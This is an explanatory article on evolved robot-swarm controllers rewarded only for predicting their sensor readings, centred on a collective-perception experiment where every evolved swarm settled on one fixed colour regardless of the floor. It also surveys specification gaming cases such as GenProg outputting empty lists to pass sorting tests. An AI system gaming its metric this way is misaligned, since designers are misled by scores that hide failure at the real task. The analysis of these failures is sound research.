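# Evolved robot controllers rewarded only for prediction: how a fixed output wins and how reward design can prevent it

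## Evolved controllers and the reward for prediction

In evolutionary robotics, a program loosely modelled on natural selection produces the software that steers a robot. The engineer writes a formula that scores behaviour, rather than rules for the robot to follow. The program tries out many candidates, copies the ones with high scores, changes the copies slightly at random and tries again. Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008) argue in their survey, *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, that the success of this process depends on how well the formula picks out the best candidates.

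Some of these formulas specify no task. One rewards a robot only for predicting its own sensor readings, in the hope that useful behaviour will emerge. Sometimes it does, but a robot can also score highly by behaving so that its readings hardly change. In one experiment, a group of simulated robots was supposed to work out which of two floor colours was more common, but gave the same answer on every floor.

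### How a controller evolves

A robot's controller turns sensor readings into motor commands. In most of the experiments that follow, it is an artificial neural network. Sensor readings enter the network as numbers, and each connection multiplies the number passing along it by a weight. Each unit in the next layer adds up its inputs and puts the sum through a fixed curve. The last layer's outputs set the wheel speeds or choose an action such as "turn left". In a feedforward network the numbers travel straight through, while a recurrent network also feeds some of its earlier values back in, which gives it a little memory. If the wiring stays the same, the weights alone determine how the robot responds, so changing them can turn a robot that swerves when a wall comes near into one that ignores its sensors.

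A genome is a list of a network's weights. Kaiser (2022), in *The Predicting Swarm*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Lübeck, uses a simple evolutionary algorithm that starts with 50 genomes of random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. To evaluate a genome, the computer loads it into the robots' networks, runs the robots in simulation for a set time, and calculates a score with a formula called the fitness function. A genome's chance of being selected as a parent is its fitness divided by the total fitness of the population. For example, if a population had three genomes with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, their chances would be 45, 30 and 25 per cent. Each weight in a copy of a parent then has a one-in-ten chance of mutating, by a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4. The next generation consists of 49 mutated copies plus the best genome of the old generation, which is kept unchanged as a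 precaution called elitism. After 100 generations, the experimenter takes the best genome and observes how the robots behave with it.

No step in this loop checks how a genome got its score. Two genomes with the same fitness have the same chance of becoming parents, even if one does what the designer intended and the other does something absurd.

Many of the experiments evolve controllers for a robot swarm, a group of simple robots with no leader or central computer. Each robot senses only its own surroundings and communicates only with robots nearby, much as ants do. A swarm can finish its job even if a few robots break down, and it can grow without a redesign. But it is awkward to program by hand. The designer wants the group to do something, such as gather in one place, but has to write code for the single robot, and the group's behavior depends on many encounters that are hard to anticipate.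 For Kaiser, this is the main reason to use an evolutionary algorithm.

### Full marks for doing nothing

When evolution produces the controller, the designer still has to write the fitness function. Nelson and colleagues describe this function as often the limiting factor in how good an evolved controller can become. It can fail in a well-known way, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's underside, and the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it.

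A simpler way to game a specification is to use a fixed output, an action or answer that stays the same whatever the input. Kaiser gives a hypothetical case in which a designer wants a robot that avoids obstacles and rewards it for every time step in which it does not hit one. Evolution will then most likely produce a robot that stands still, since a robot that never moves never hits anything. For illustration, over 1,000 time steps, a robot that explores the room and bumps into something five times scores 995, while one that stands still scores 1,000, the same as a robot that explores without hitting anything. This fitness function therefore gives exploring no advantage over standing still, and exploring risks collisions. The designer can fix this by rewarding movement too. Kaiser cites an experiment on real robots in which Heinerman and colleagues evolved obstacle avoidance by rewarding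 high forward speed, little turning and low readings on the proximity sensors.

Evolved software has passed its tests with a fixed output. GenProg repairs faulty programs by generating variants of their code, scoring each variant by the tests it passes, and continuing the search from the high scorers (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025, *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*). MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a faulty sorting program. According to Weimer (2013), in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, a talk by one of GenProg's creators, the tests checked only whether the output was in sorted order, and GenProg's repair was to output the empty set every time. This passed because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. The tests did not check that the output contained the same items as the input, which a full specification of sorting also requires.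 With more tests, Weimer reports, GenProg produced a better repair.

Gaps like the one in those tests are to be expected, because tests check only some cases and some properties. Le Goues and colleagues point out that one can always construct a program that satisfies such a partial specification but fails the full one. Weimer drew a practical rule from GenProg's mishaps, which is to ask, before trusting a test, whether an empty program, an endless loop, or a program that always crashes could pass it. Similarly, a designer can ask, before trusting a fitness function, what a robot would score if its output never changed.

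*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers, and several of them would have failed that check. Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and measured each jump by the greatest height the creature's centre of gravity reached. Some runs ended with a tall tower that reached a great height without moving. When its fitness function capped processor use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because sleeping uses no processor time.

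Another story from the collection is closely related, though it involves no fixed output. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve networks that could learn, within a lifetime, which objects were food and which were poison. They changed which objects were edible every generation, but always presented food and poison in strict alternation. Some high-scoring networks had almost no internal connections and left most of their sensory input unused. They just alternated between eating and refusing. Because the order was so regular, sensing the objects brought no benefit, and the behaviour disappeared once the researchers randomised the order.

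Such anecdotes prove that this happens but are little evidence of how often. Lehman and colleagues chose theirs from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection. They do think that a mismatch between what experimenters meant to select for and what they actually selected for is probably the most common surprise in the field. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, adds that published papers would understate the problem because researchers usually fix the fitness function by trial and error before the real experiment begins, and often leave the failed versions out of the report.

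### Why designers wanted a reward without a task

Patching is slow, and Kaiser describes a dilemma that designers face in rewarding a task even before any gaming starts. If the fitness function rewards only the finished job, the random networks of the first generation all score zero because none gets close to finishing, so selection has no differences to work with. Rewarding particular movements that should lead to the finished job gives evolution something to select, but the designer has then assumed a solution in advance, and better solutions that use different movements may never appear.

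Nelson and colleagues judged progress in their field partly by how little the designer had to know about the task beforehand. In the work they surveyed, even simple behaviours such as avoiding objects often relied on complicated fitness functions that steered evolution towards a solution the researchers already knew. Robots may one day have to work in conditions their makers did not foresee, and a method that needs a hand-made formula for each task will not help them there.

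A fitness function that is not tied to a task might avoid these problems. Novelty search, for example, rewards behaviour that differs from what earlier genomes did. *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise* (Kaiser and Hamann, 2024) presents a method that rewards correct predictions instead. The formula can stay the same from one experiment to the next, and it works with any sensors because it does not depend on what their readings mean. Each robot can compute its share of the score from its own data, without an overhead observer, so evolution can continue on real robots while they are in use. The score also takes little computation. Separate runs tend to end in different behaviours, so a user can pick one that suits.

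Kaiser and Hamann expected rewarding prediction to work particularly well in swarms. A lone robot in an unchanging room has very little to predict, but robots in a swarm move around one another and affect each other's sensor readings. They thought this interaction could bring out more active behaviour.

They also state the drawback, which is that the desired behaviour is not guaranteed to appear. This matters little if a researcher only wants to see what evolves, but it matters more when the robots have a job. A fitness function that rewards only prediction specifies nothing about the task, whereas a slightly wrong task-specific one still specifies most of it. Whether the robots do the job therefore depends on whether doing it happens to make their sensor readings predictable.

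### Minimize surprise, step by step

The method is called minimize surprise, where surprise is the difference between a robot's sensor readings and its predictions of them. The idea is loosely based on the free-energy principle, a theory of the brain by the neuroscientist Karl Friston.

Each robot has two neural networks, a controller and a predictor. The controller takes the current sensor readings and the robot's last action, and outputs the next action. The predictor, a recurrent network, takes the same sensor readings and the action the controller has just chosen, and predicts every sensor reading one time step ahead. It needs the action as an input because what the robot senses next depends on whether it turns or drives on.

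A single genome holds the weights of both networks, so the algorithm copies, mutates and discards them together. For an evaluation, every robot in the swarm receives the same genome. "Population" can therefore mean either the identical robots in the arena or the competing genomes in the computer. Kaiser and Hamann's main series of simulations used 100 robots and 50 genomes. Each genome went through ten runs of 500 time steps, and the lowest of the ten scores counted as its fitness, which penalizes genomes that do well only from a lucky starting position.

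Because the robots are copies of one another, a mutation changes all of them at once. If it makes a robot move more or less, it does the same to the robot's neighbours, which changes the sensor readings the predictor has to forecast.

The score for a run is

F = (1 / TNR) Σₜ Σₙ Σᵣ (1 − |pᵣⁿ(t) − sᵣⁿ(t)|)

Here T is the number of time steps in the run, N the number of robots and R the number of sensors on each robot. The reading of sensor r on robot n at time t is sᵣⁿ(t), and the robot's predictor had forecast pᵣⁿ(t). The vertical bars give the size of the difference without its sign. The sum runs over all time steps, robots and sensors, and dividing it by TNR gives an average with a maximum of 1. When both readings and forecasts are binary, a correct forecast adds 1 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0, so F is the share of forecasts that were correct. With 500 time steps, 100 robots and the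 14 binary sensors that Kaiser and Hamann used, one run involves 700,000 comparisons.

The formula has no term for the robot's actions, so it scores only the predictor. The controller spreads or dies out with the predictor that shares its genome. Kaiser explains why this arrangement calls for evolution. A predictor could learn by ordinary training, since the next sensor reading always supplies the right answer, but the controller has no right answer to learn from because nobody has said what the robots should do. Evolution needs only a score for the pair.

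That number can rise in two ways. The predictor can improve, bringing its forecasts closer to the sensor readings, or the robots can behave in ways that make those readings easier to predict. Kaiser and Hamann write that it is generally hard to tell which has happened in a given run.

In an invented example, a robot has one binary sensor that reads 1 when a wall is within reach and 0 otherwise. During a run of 100 time steps, the robot wanders and meets a wall ten times at irregular moments, staying near it for three steps each time. The sensor therefore reads 1 in 30 steps and 0 in the other 70. A predictor that always outputs 0 is right 70 times, so F is 0.70.

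A better predictor can raise the score without any change in behaviour. A predictor that repeats the latest reading is wrong only when the reading changes, which happens twice per wall, so it makes 20 errors and scores 0.80. A predictor with enough memory to count to three also gets the departures right and scores 0.90. It still gets the ten arrivals wrong, because they can't be predicted from the earlier readings.

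The second route keeps the crude predictor, which always outputs 0, and changes the controller so that the robot stays in the middle of the floor. The sensor then reads 0 for all 100 steps, and F is 1. A robot that presses against a wall does equally well if its predictor always outputs 1. The second route therefore scores higher than the best predictor on the first, without using memory or the sensor.

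| Behaviour of the robot | Predictor | Errors in 100 steps | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanders, meets ten walls | Always outputs 0 | 30 | 0.70 |
| Wanders, meets ten walls | Repeats the latest reading | 20 | 0.80 |
| Wanders, meets ten walls | Counts three steps per wall | 10 | 0.90 |
| Stands still on open floor | Always outputs 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The second route is intentional, because it is how the method produces behaviour. If the controller had no influence on the score, selection could not act on it and it would drift at random. Predictable behaviour can also be useful. Robots that travel as a flock keep their neighbours in roughly the same places, which steadies their sensor readings, and the user may want a flock. But F gives the same credit to a flock and to a parked robot if their sensors are equally easy to predict.

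### The first experiment

In 2014, Hamann tested the method in *Evolving Prediction Machines* on a very simple simulated swarm of 20 agents moving along a ring. At each time step, an agent either kept its direction or reversed it, but could not stop. Agents could pass through one another without effect, and a little random noise disturbed their speed. Each agent had four binary sensors, two facing each way along the ring. A sensor read 1 if at least one other agent was in the stretch it covered.

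The controller network had five inputs (the four sensor readings and the last action), two hidden units and one output. The predictor network had the same five inputs, four recurrent hidden units and four outputs, one forecast per sensor. Hamann evolved 50 genomes for 30 generations, with elitism and a 5 per cent chance of mutation per weight. The fitness function, an earlier form of the formula above, summed the correct forecasts over the four sensors and averaged them over time, agents and ten simulation runs, so its maximum was 4 instead of 1.

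Hamann varied the length of the ring, so the 20 agents were more tightly packed on shorter rings. Each of ten lengths from 5 to 50 had 200 independent runs of evolution, and the figures below are the medians of the best fitness in the last generation.

| Ring length | Density | Median best fitness (of 4) | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Highest | 3.68 | 92% |
| 25 | Medium | 3.33 | 83% |
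| 50 | Lowest | 3.64 | 91% |

The score was lowest at medium density and higher at both extremes. Hamann's explanation is that sensor readings change little on a crowded ring, where most sensors detect a neighbour nearly all the time, and on a sparse ring, where most detect nobody. At medium density, neighbours keep moving in and out of range. Kaiser and Hamann later described the limiting case of crowding in a different world, a grid of 100 cells holding 100 robots. Every cell is full, so every sensor always reads 1. Evolution would arrive at a predictor that always outputs 1, and the controller's behaviour would make no difference.

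These medians reflect how predictable the surroundings were at least as much as how well the predictors worked. A network that always output 0 would have done well on the longest ring. Hamann did not report what this constant prediction would score at each length, so the medians can't be used to tell how much the evolved predictors improved on it. Hamann also chose the density, and a genome could change the spacing of the agents on the ring but not the ring's length.

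Hamann sorted the evolved behaviours into four kinds by whether the agents travelled and whether they stayed close together. In aggregation they stayed close without travelling, in flocking they stayed close and travelled, and in dispersion they kept apart without travelling. In the fourth kind, which Hamann called random, they travelled without reacting to one another. According to Kaiser's summary of the results, crowded rings led more often to aggregation and sparse ones to dispersion, while flocking, the most complex of the four, emerged at densities in between, where the readings were hardest to predict.

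Two of these behaviours look much like fixed outputs. The agents had no command for standing still, but the dispersed ones stayed in place by reversing direction repeatedly. A controller that output "reverse" at every step would produce that motion, and one that output "keep direction" at every step would produce the random behaviour. Hamann did not publish the controllers' outputs, so this is an inference from how the agents moved. Fixed outputs do not explain aggregation and flocking, because agents that start at random positions can hardly end up side by side unless their controllers respond to their neighbours. A reward for prediction alone therefore produced, in at least some runs, controllers that used their sensors.

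## The experiment in which robots settled on a fixed opinion

The agents on Hamann's ring had no task, so no behaviour could be wrong. In *Evolution of Collective Decision-Making Mechanisms for Collective Perception*, Kaiser, Potten and Hamann (2023) applied the same method to a task with a correct answer. They simulated 20 robots that drove over a floor of black and white tiles and had to agree on which colour was more common. They evolved the rule each robot used to pick its answer, and in one part of the study they rewarded only the prediction of sensor readings.

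The task is known as collective perception. Valentini, Brambilla and colleagues proposed it in *Collective Perception of Environmental Features in a Robot Swarm* (2016) as a scenario for comparing ways a swarm can make decisions. No robot sees the whole floor, so each one needs information from its neighbours as well as its own sample. A robot's opinion is its current answer, black or white. The swarm reaches consensus when all the robots hold the same opinion, whether or not it is correct.

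Other researchers had evolved networks for this task, but they rewarded the robots for holding the correct opinion. Kaiser and colleagues believed they were the first to try a reward that did not depend on the task. They hoped it would allow evolution to find unusual solutions. They also thought it might produce faster decisions, because a robot can easily predict its neighbours' opinions once everyone agrees.

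### The floor and the robots

The simulated arena is a walled square, 2 m on a side, with a floor of 400 tiles, each 10 cm wide. The prediction-only runs all used a problem difficulty of 0.52, meaning that 34 per cent of the tiles were one colour and 66 per cent the other, for example 136 black and 264 white.

Each robot is 7 cm across and drives at up to 10 cm per second. Five sensors at the front detect walls and other robots within 10 cm. A sensor on the underside reads the floor five times a second and gives 0 for black or 1 for white. Robots within 70 cm of each other can exchange messages. At the start of a trial, half of the robots hold the opinion "black" and the other half hold the opinion "white".

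A hand-written program drives the robot. The robot goes straight for a random time, 40 seconds on average, turns on the spot for up to 4.5 seconds, and sets off again. It turns away from obstacles, and an extra routine frees it if it gets stuck. The program runs throughout the trial, and the robot's opinion does not affect it. A robot therefore could not make its floor sensor predictable by stopping on one tile, as the robot in the earlier invented example did by staying in the middle of the floor.

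### One robot's cycle

While it drives, each robot repeats four steps, which Kaiser and colleagues based on the work of Valentini and colleagues:

1. **Explore.** The robot samples the floor for a random time, 10 seconds on average, and calculates the share of readings that match its current opinion.
2. **Broadcast.** It sends out its opinion once a second. The length of the broadcast is random, with an average of 10 seconds multiplied by the share from step 1.
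3. **Listen.** For 3 seconds it records its neighbours' opinions. It stores at most four, and no more than one from each neighbour.
4. **Update.** It chooses black or white as its opinion for the next cycle.

The second step favours the correct answer. On a floor that is 66 per cent white, a robot whose opinion is white broadcasts for about 6.6 seconds on average, and a robot whose opinion is black for about 3.4 seconds. A listening robot is therefore more likely to hear "white", even if equal numbers of robots hold each opinion.

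Engineers have two standard hand-written rules for the fourth step. Under the voter model, the robot adopts the opinion of one randomly chosen neighbour. Under the majority rule, it adopts the most common opinion among its neighbours and itself. Neither rule uses readings of the floor. Kaiser and colleagues ran each rule 1,000 times at difficulty 0.52. Swarms reached the correct consensus in 97.1 per cent of runs with the voter model and 83.5 per cent with the majority rule. The hand-written steps therefore pass on enough information for a swarm to solve the task if the update rule uses it.

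Evolution determined only the fourth step. The controller, which steered the agents in the ring experiment, here made just one choice, black or white.

### What the robots had to predict

The predictor forecast three sensor values. Two of them are "virtual" sensors, which the robot computes from the messages it has stored.

| Sensor | What it measures | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | Share of the stored neighbour opinions that are white | 0 to 1 |
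| s1 | Number of stored opinions, divided by the maximum of four | 0 to 1 |
| s2 | Colour of the floor under the robot | 0 (black) or 1 (white) |

If a robot has heard from three neighbours, for example, and two of them said white, s0 is 0.67 and s1 is 0.75.

The two networks work as in the earlier experiments, except that an opinion replaces the action. The controller has three hidden units and the predictor has four. The predictor forecasts the values of s0, s1 and s2 at the robot's next update. That update comes one cycle later, typically after 15 to 20 seconds, when the robot is usually over a different part of the floor.

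Neither network receives the share of matching readings from the first step. The controller's only direct evidence about the floor is s2, the colour of one tile at one moment. On these floors, that is the more common colour about two-thirds of the time. s0 could also provide indirect evidence, because robots with the correct opinion broadcast for longer.

The fitness function is the same average as before, except that Kaiser and colleagues take it over all the updates in the swarm instead of over a fixed number of time steps, because the cycles have random lengths and some robots update more often than others. The three sensors carry equal weight. With a cycle of about 18 seconds, a robot makes roughly 11 updates in a 200-second trial, so the score of one trial averages about 650 comparisons between forecasts and readings.

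The formula contains no term for the correct answer. The floor affects the score only through s2, and a robot's opinion cannot change what s2 reads.

### A precaution against fixed answers

Each run of evolution had a population of 50 genomes and lasted 300 generations. Every weight had a one-in-five chance of mutating. Kaiser and colleagues repeated the process ten times from different random populations.

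The researchers tested every genome in six trials of 200 seconds. Three trials each used a different pattern of black and white tiles, and the other three used the same patterns with the colours swapped. Black was therefore the more common colour in half the trials and white in the other half. The genome's fitness was its lowest score in the six trials.

Kaiser, whose thesis also describes the experiment, explains there that the swapped patterns were meant to stop evolution from producing robots that always give the same answer. This would work well if robots were rewarded for correct opinions. A genome that always chose white would score zero on the three mostly black floors, and since only the lowest score counts, its fitness would be zero.

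The precaution of swapping the colours does not work when fitness depends only on prediction. A swarm that always chooses white agrees just as completely on a black floor as on a white one, and its members can predict one another's opinions equally well on both. The swap changes what the predictor has to forecast for s2, but it adds no penalty for a wrong consensus.

### What evolved

Fitness rose over the generations, and the best genomes of the final generation had a median score of 0.81. Kaiser and colleagues then examined the best genome from each of the ten runs. The swarm reached consensus in every trial of these genomes, after a median of 41.1 seconds. The median exit probability, the share of trials that ended in the correct consensus, was 50 per cent.

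| Update rule at difficulty 0.52 | Time to consensus | Exit probability |
|---|---|---|
| Voter model | 154.7 s | 97.1% |
| Majority rule | 84.5 s | 83.5% |
| Evolved with prediction-only fitness | 41.1 s | 50% |

The figures for the two hand-written rules come from the 1,000 longer trials, each lasting up to 400 seconds. Those for the evolved rules come from ten genomes, each tested in six trials. The difference in accuracy is still too large for the different test conditions to explain.

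Some of the ten genomes always led the swarm to settle on black and the others always on white, whatever the floor looked like. Kaiser and colleagues do not report how many genomes led to each colour. Because each colour was more common in three of the six trials, every genome gave the correct answer exactly half the time. That 50 per cent depends on the choice of floors, so if four of the six had been mostly white, a genome that always led to white would have been correct in 67 per cent of trials.

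According to Kaiser's thesis, half of the 20 robots started with the final opinion, and the other ten switched to it at the end of their first cycle, the first time they ran their controllers. The swarm therefore reached consensus when the slowest of those ten finished its first cycle, not through robots exchanging opinions.

A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, supports this account. Suppose that exploring takes 10 seconds on average, broadcasting 5 seconds on average and listening exactly 3 seconds, with the first two times drawn from the exponential distributions used in the experiment. The slowest of ten robots then finishes its first cycle after about 39 seconds on average, which is close to the measured consensus time of 41.1 seconds. The robots therefore spent most of the time to consensus waiting for the hand-written timers to run out.

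The robots kept broadcasting and listening afterwards, but every message now carried the same opinion, which made s0 trivial to predict. The second sensor, s1, was also easy to predict because the robots' message stores were almost always full, which kept it close to 1. Kaiser and colleagues conclude that evolution had exploited the easiest way to raise fitness. The next section calculates how much the fixed opinion added to the score.

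Only s2 still varied with the floor. Kaiser and colleagues plotted the average sensor readings and forecasts for one representative genome. The average forecast for s2 was higher on a mostly white floor than on a mostly black one, closely following the real readings. The predictor's output therefore depended on the floor, although the controller's did not. But a predictor that only repeated the latest floor reading would match the average just as well, while getting many individual forecasts wrong, so the match does not show that the predictor had identified the more common colour.

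### Which measurement exposed the failure

Most of the measurements looked good. Fitness rose and then levelled off at a high value, as it does when evolution works. The swarm always reached agreement, and did so in about half the time the majority rule needed. Kaiser and colleagues had hoped that rewarding prediction would lead to faster decisions.

All three of these measurements can be taken without knowing the correct answer. Fitness is based on how well a robot's forecasts match its own sensor readings, while the consensus rate and consensus time are based on agreement among the robots. Only exit probability compared the swarm's answer with the floor, and it was no better than chance.

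With each of the ten genomes, the swarm chose the same colour in all six trials. This rules out random guessing, which would also give an exit probability of 50 per cent, because a guessing swarm would choose the same colour six times only once in 32 attempts. The plots for the representative genome are more direct evidence, since the controller's output was the same on a black floor as on a white one.

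Swapping the floors did not prevent the fixed opinion, but it made the fixed opinion much easier to notice. If black had been the more common colour in every trial, a genome that always chose black would have had an exit probability of 100 per cent, and its speed would have made it look like an excellent decision-maker.

When Kaiser and colleagues compared their other evolved rules with the voter model and the majority rule, they made black the more common colour in every test, after control experiments with white had given similar results. They left out the prediction-only genomes because none of them made real decisions. If they had included one that always chose black, it would have beaten both standard rules on speed and accuracy. The control experiments with white would have revealed that its choice was fixed.

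Bias of this kind can appear in other evolved swarms too. In *Detecting evolutionary bias in the decision-making of robotic swarms*, Trendafilov, Almansoori and colleagues (2024) studied a controller for 21 simulated robots that had to find the best of three sites. The best site could be on the left, in the middle or on the right, and the controller had evolved with all three arrangements. In tests, the swarm reached a stable consensus when the best site was on the left, but only an intermittent one when it was in the middle or on the right. They warn that the genomes with the highest fitness often have a strong bias, which a designer cannot see from fitness alone.

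Trendafilov and colleagues propose finding such controllers automatically by measuring disagreement. At each moment they collect the pairs of closest neighbours that are broadcasting different opinions and calculate the entropy of that set, which is zero when the whole swarm agrees. This worked for their controller because its bias showed up as unstable agreement in some arrangements, but it would not have worked for the colour task. A swarm that always chooses white soon has zero entropy on every floor, so by this measure it looks perfectly consistent. To catch a fixed opinion, the tester has to know the correct answer, or at least check that the swarm's answer changes when the floor does.

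### One experiment, reported twice

Kaiser's thesis, submitted a year before the paper, reports the same settings and almost the same results. The median best fitness (0.81) and the exit probability (50 per cent) are identical. The consensus time is 41.7 seconds instead of 41.1, possibly because the thesis gives a mean and the paper gives a median of means. The two texts almost certainly describe the same ten runs, so the thesis is not an independent replication.

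Kaiser's thesis calls the evolved behaviours "of no practical use" and presents the fixed opinion as a foreseeable risk. In the thesis's other experiments, the evolved controllers moved the robots, which changed what their sensors detected. In the colour task, a robot's opinion can change what its neighbours report but not the colour of the floor. Kaiser points out that evolution can therefore make only the predictions about opinions easier, and that this might lead to swarms that always choose the same option. Kaiser wrote the thesis after the runs, so this passage alone does not prove that anyone expected the result, but the swapped floors show that the researchers had considered the possibility when they designed the experiment.

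The minimize surprise approach produced collective decision-making in the thesis version that also penalized a wrong consensus, but not in the version that rewarded prediction alone. Short summaries of the project can obscure this difference, as when Kaiser lists collective decision-making among the behaviours the approach had produced in AIhub's *New voices in AI* (2022).

The researchers did not pursue the prediction-only version. They had planned to evolve controllers at difficulty 0.25 as well, where one colour covers 80 per cent of the floor, but dropped this after seeing the results at 0.52. Kaiser (2024) returned to evolved decision-making to understand how successful controllers work, and used the findings to write two update rules by hand. These were more efficient than the voter model and the majority rule, but the study did not revisit the failed runs. The dblp publication list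 for Tanja Katharina Kaiser, last updated in November 2025, includes no later paper on them. No replication by another group is known as of late 2026.

The direct evidence is therefore ten runs in one simulator, with one swarm size and one problem difficulty. All ten ended in a fixed opinion, so this outcome is common under these settings, but it may not be inevitable. If each run had a one in ten chance of producing a working decision rule, there would still be about a one in three chance that none of the ten runs produced one.

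## Why the fixed opinion scored so well

The fitness function gives the three sensors equal weight, so the score splits into three parts:

F = (A₀ + A₁ + A₂) / 3

A₀, A₁ and A₂ are the average accuracies (1 minus the error) of the forecasts for s0 (the share of white opinions among the neighbours), s1 (how full the message store is) and s2 (the floor colour). Each sensor can add at most one third to the score. Kaiser and colleagues report a median total score of 0.81 but no scores for individual sensors, so the calculations below are illustrations based on the experiment's settings, not measurements.

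### What each sensor contributed

The message stores were almost always full regardless of the robots' opinions, so a predictor that always outputs 1 for s1 earns nearly all of the reward for s1, which is a third of the total.

The controller's choice of opinion affects s0. If every robot always picks white, s0 is 1 at every update and a constant forecast of 1 is always right. If each robot instead picks its opinion by tossing a coin, the swarm never agrees, and a robot that has stored four opinions gets an s0 of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, with 0.5 the most likely. The best constant forecast is then 0.5, with an average error of 0.19. This makes A₀ 0.81 instead of 1 and lowers F by about 0.06. No other kind of agreement could add more to F through s0 than the fixed opinion does.

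The floor sensor is harder to forecast, and the robots' opinions have no effect on it. At a problem difficulty of 0.52, the commoner colour covers 1/1.52 of the floor, or 65.8 per cent. Between two updates a robot usually drives far enough that the next tile is close to a random draw. Suppose the floor is mostly white, so that the reading is 1 with probability 0.658, and let m be the predictor's average forecast. If the forecasts carry no information about the particular tile that comes next, then

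A₂ = 0.658 m + 0.342 (1 − m)

The table gives the total for four kinds of forecast, with s0 and s1 both predicted perfectly.

| Forecast for s2 | A₂ | F |
|---|---|---|
| Always the rarer colour | 0.342 | 0.78 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.83 |
| Average forecast equal to the colour's share of the floor | 0.550 | 0.85 |
| Always the commoner colour | 0.658 | 0.89 |

The formula for A₂ is linear in m, so the best forecast is at one end of the range. Always predicting the more common colour therefore scores higher than predicting its true share. This happens because the score is based on absolute error. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) explains that absolute error rewards a forecast of the median, whereas squared error rewards a forecast of the mean. For a reading that can only be 0 or 1, the median is the more common value.

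### From 0.85 to the reported 0.81

A predictor that always output the same colour would have scored about 0.78 on the three floors where that colour was rarer. Only a genome's lowest score counted, and the reported median is higher than 0.78, so the predictor must have done something better in most runs. Swapping the colours therefore penalized a fixed colour prediction from the predictor, but not a fixed opinion from the controller.

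In the representative genome that Kaiser and colleagues plotted, the average forecast for s2 followed the average reading. This corresponds to the third row of the table, with a score of 0.85. Three small losses can account for most of the remaining gap.

The first is early disagreement, since half the robots start with the opinion that the swarm later abandons. When a robot makes its first update, roughly half of the others have already made theirs, so about a quarter of the opinions it hears are still the abandoned one. Few of these remain by its second or third update. Averaged over 11 updates, this disagreement lowers A₀ by about 0.03 and F by about 0.01.

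The predictor's output also passes through an S-shaped curve that approaches 0 and 1 without reaching them. If the forecasts for s0 and s1 reach only 0.98, F drops by another 0.01.

Luck also lowers F for a predictor that repeats the latest floor reading. It gets 55 per cent of the roughly 220 readings in a trial right on average, but this share varies by about three percentage points from trial to trial. The lowest of six trials is typically about four points below the average, which reduces F by a little over 0.01.

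Together these losses bring 0.85 down to between 0.81 and 0.82. This agrees with the reported figure, but the agreement is weak evidence for the details. A predictor that always output 0.5 for the floor would start from 0.83, lose nothing to chance, and also end up near 0.81. The only evidence for the first account over this one is the plotted forecasts, which come from one genome.

Kaiser's thesis describes the score as a median prediction accuracy of 81 per cent, but that figure combines uneven accuracies. If s0 and s1 together contributed 1.95 of a possible 2, then A₂ in the lowest-scoring trial was 0.48, about as accurate as tossing a coin.

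### A wrong consensus scores as well as a right one

On any floor, s0 stays at 1 if every robot holds the opinion "white" and at 0 if every robot holds "black". A predictor evolved with the controller can forecast either value without error. The message stores might fill slightly more reliably when the consensus is correct, because the robots then broadcast for longer, but s1 was close to its maximum anyway.

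The score therefore does not directly reward a correct consensus. The paper does not discuss it, but the way the networks are wired implies that a correct consensus could have raised the score indirectly. The predictor receives s0 and the robot's own opinion as inputs. In a swarm that decides correctly, these inputs indicate the more common colour, and the predictor could use them to forecast s2. That would raise A₂ from 0.55 to 0.66 and F by about 0.036. If the swarm's opinion is fixed, s0 is the same on every floor and so gives no information about which colour is more common.

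### What a real decision costs

Reaching a correct decision takes time, because the robots have to exchange opinions until the better-supported one wins. When Kaiser and colleagues rewarded correct opinions on floors of the same difficulty, the evolved swarms took a median of 90.7 seconds to reach consensus, compared with 41.1 seconds for the fixed opinion. Until they reach consensus, the robots receive a changing mixture of opinions, which makes s0 harder to predict.

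Suppose that forecasts of s0 are 70 per cent accurate before consensus and perfect afterwards. In a trial of 200 seconds, the loss is

(0.30 / 3) × (time to consensus / 200)

This comes to about 0.020 for the fixed opinion at 41 seconds and 0.045 for the correct decision at 91 seconds. The slower swarm loses about 0.025 of fitness and gets no reward for its correct answer. The 70 per cent is a guess and probably too low. With the 81 per cent accuracy of the coin-tossing swarm, the difference falls to 0.016.

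The indirect benefit could offset much of this. A swarm that agrees after 91 seconds has 109 seconds left in which its opinion could help the predictor, and that help would add about 0.02 to the score. In theory, an ideal pair of networks that decided correctly might therefore have scored about as well as the fixed opinion.

The evolved swarms that decided correctly do not seem to have gained that benefit. In another part of the study, Kaiser and colleagues used a hybrid fitness that reduced the prediction score when robots ended a trial with the wrong opinion. A swarm that agreed on the right colour kept its full prediction score, so the two experiments are roughly comparable. At difficulty 0.52, the median best score was 0.77 with hybrid fitness, after twice as many generations, and 0.81 with prediction-only fitness. This suggests that deciding correctly lowered the prediction score by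 up to 0.04. The true difference is probably somewhat smaller, because three of the ten hybrid runs produced swarms that failed to agree in some or all of their trials, and the resulting penalties lowered the median.

A fitness difference of 0.025 can matter because selection repeats every generation. With parents chosen in proportion to fitness, a genome that scores 0.810 is about 3 per cent more likely to be copied than one that scores 0.785. If nothing else changed, the ratio of its copies to the other's would grow more than twentyfold in 100 generations. Elitism adds to this advantage by protecting the best genome, however narrow its lead.

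### Why the search found it so easily

A controller that ignores its inputs is easy to produce. The controller in the colour task has four inputs (the three sensors and the robot's last opinion), and one of them, s1, hardly varied. In *Learning from Evolution*, Kaiser (2024) analysed networks of the same design evolved with a reward for correct opinions, and found that s1 worked much like a bias value, a constant input that pushes the output in one direction regardless of the other inputs. A few changes to the weights along the path from s1 are enough to hold the opinion at white or black.

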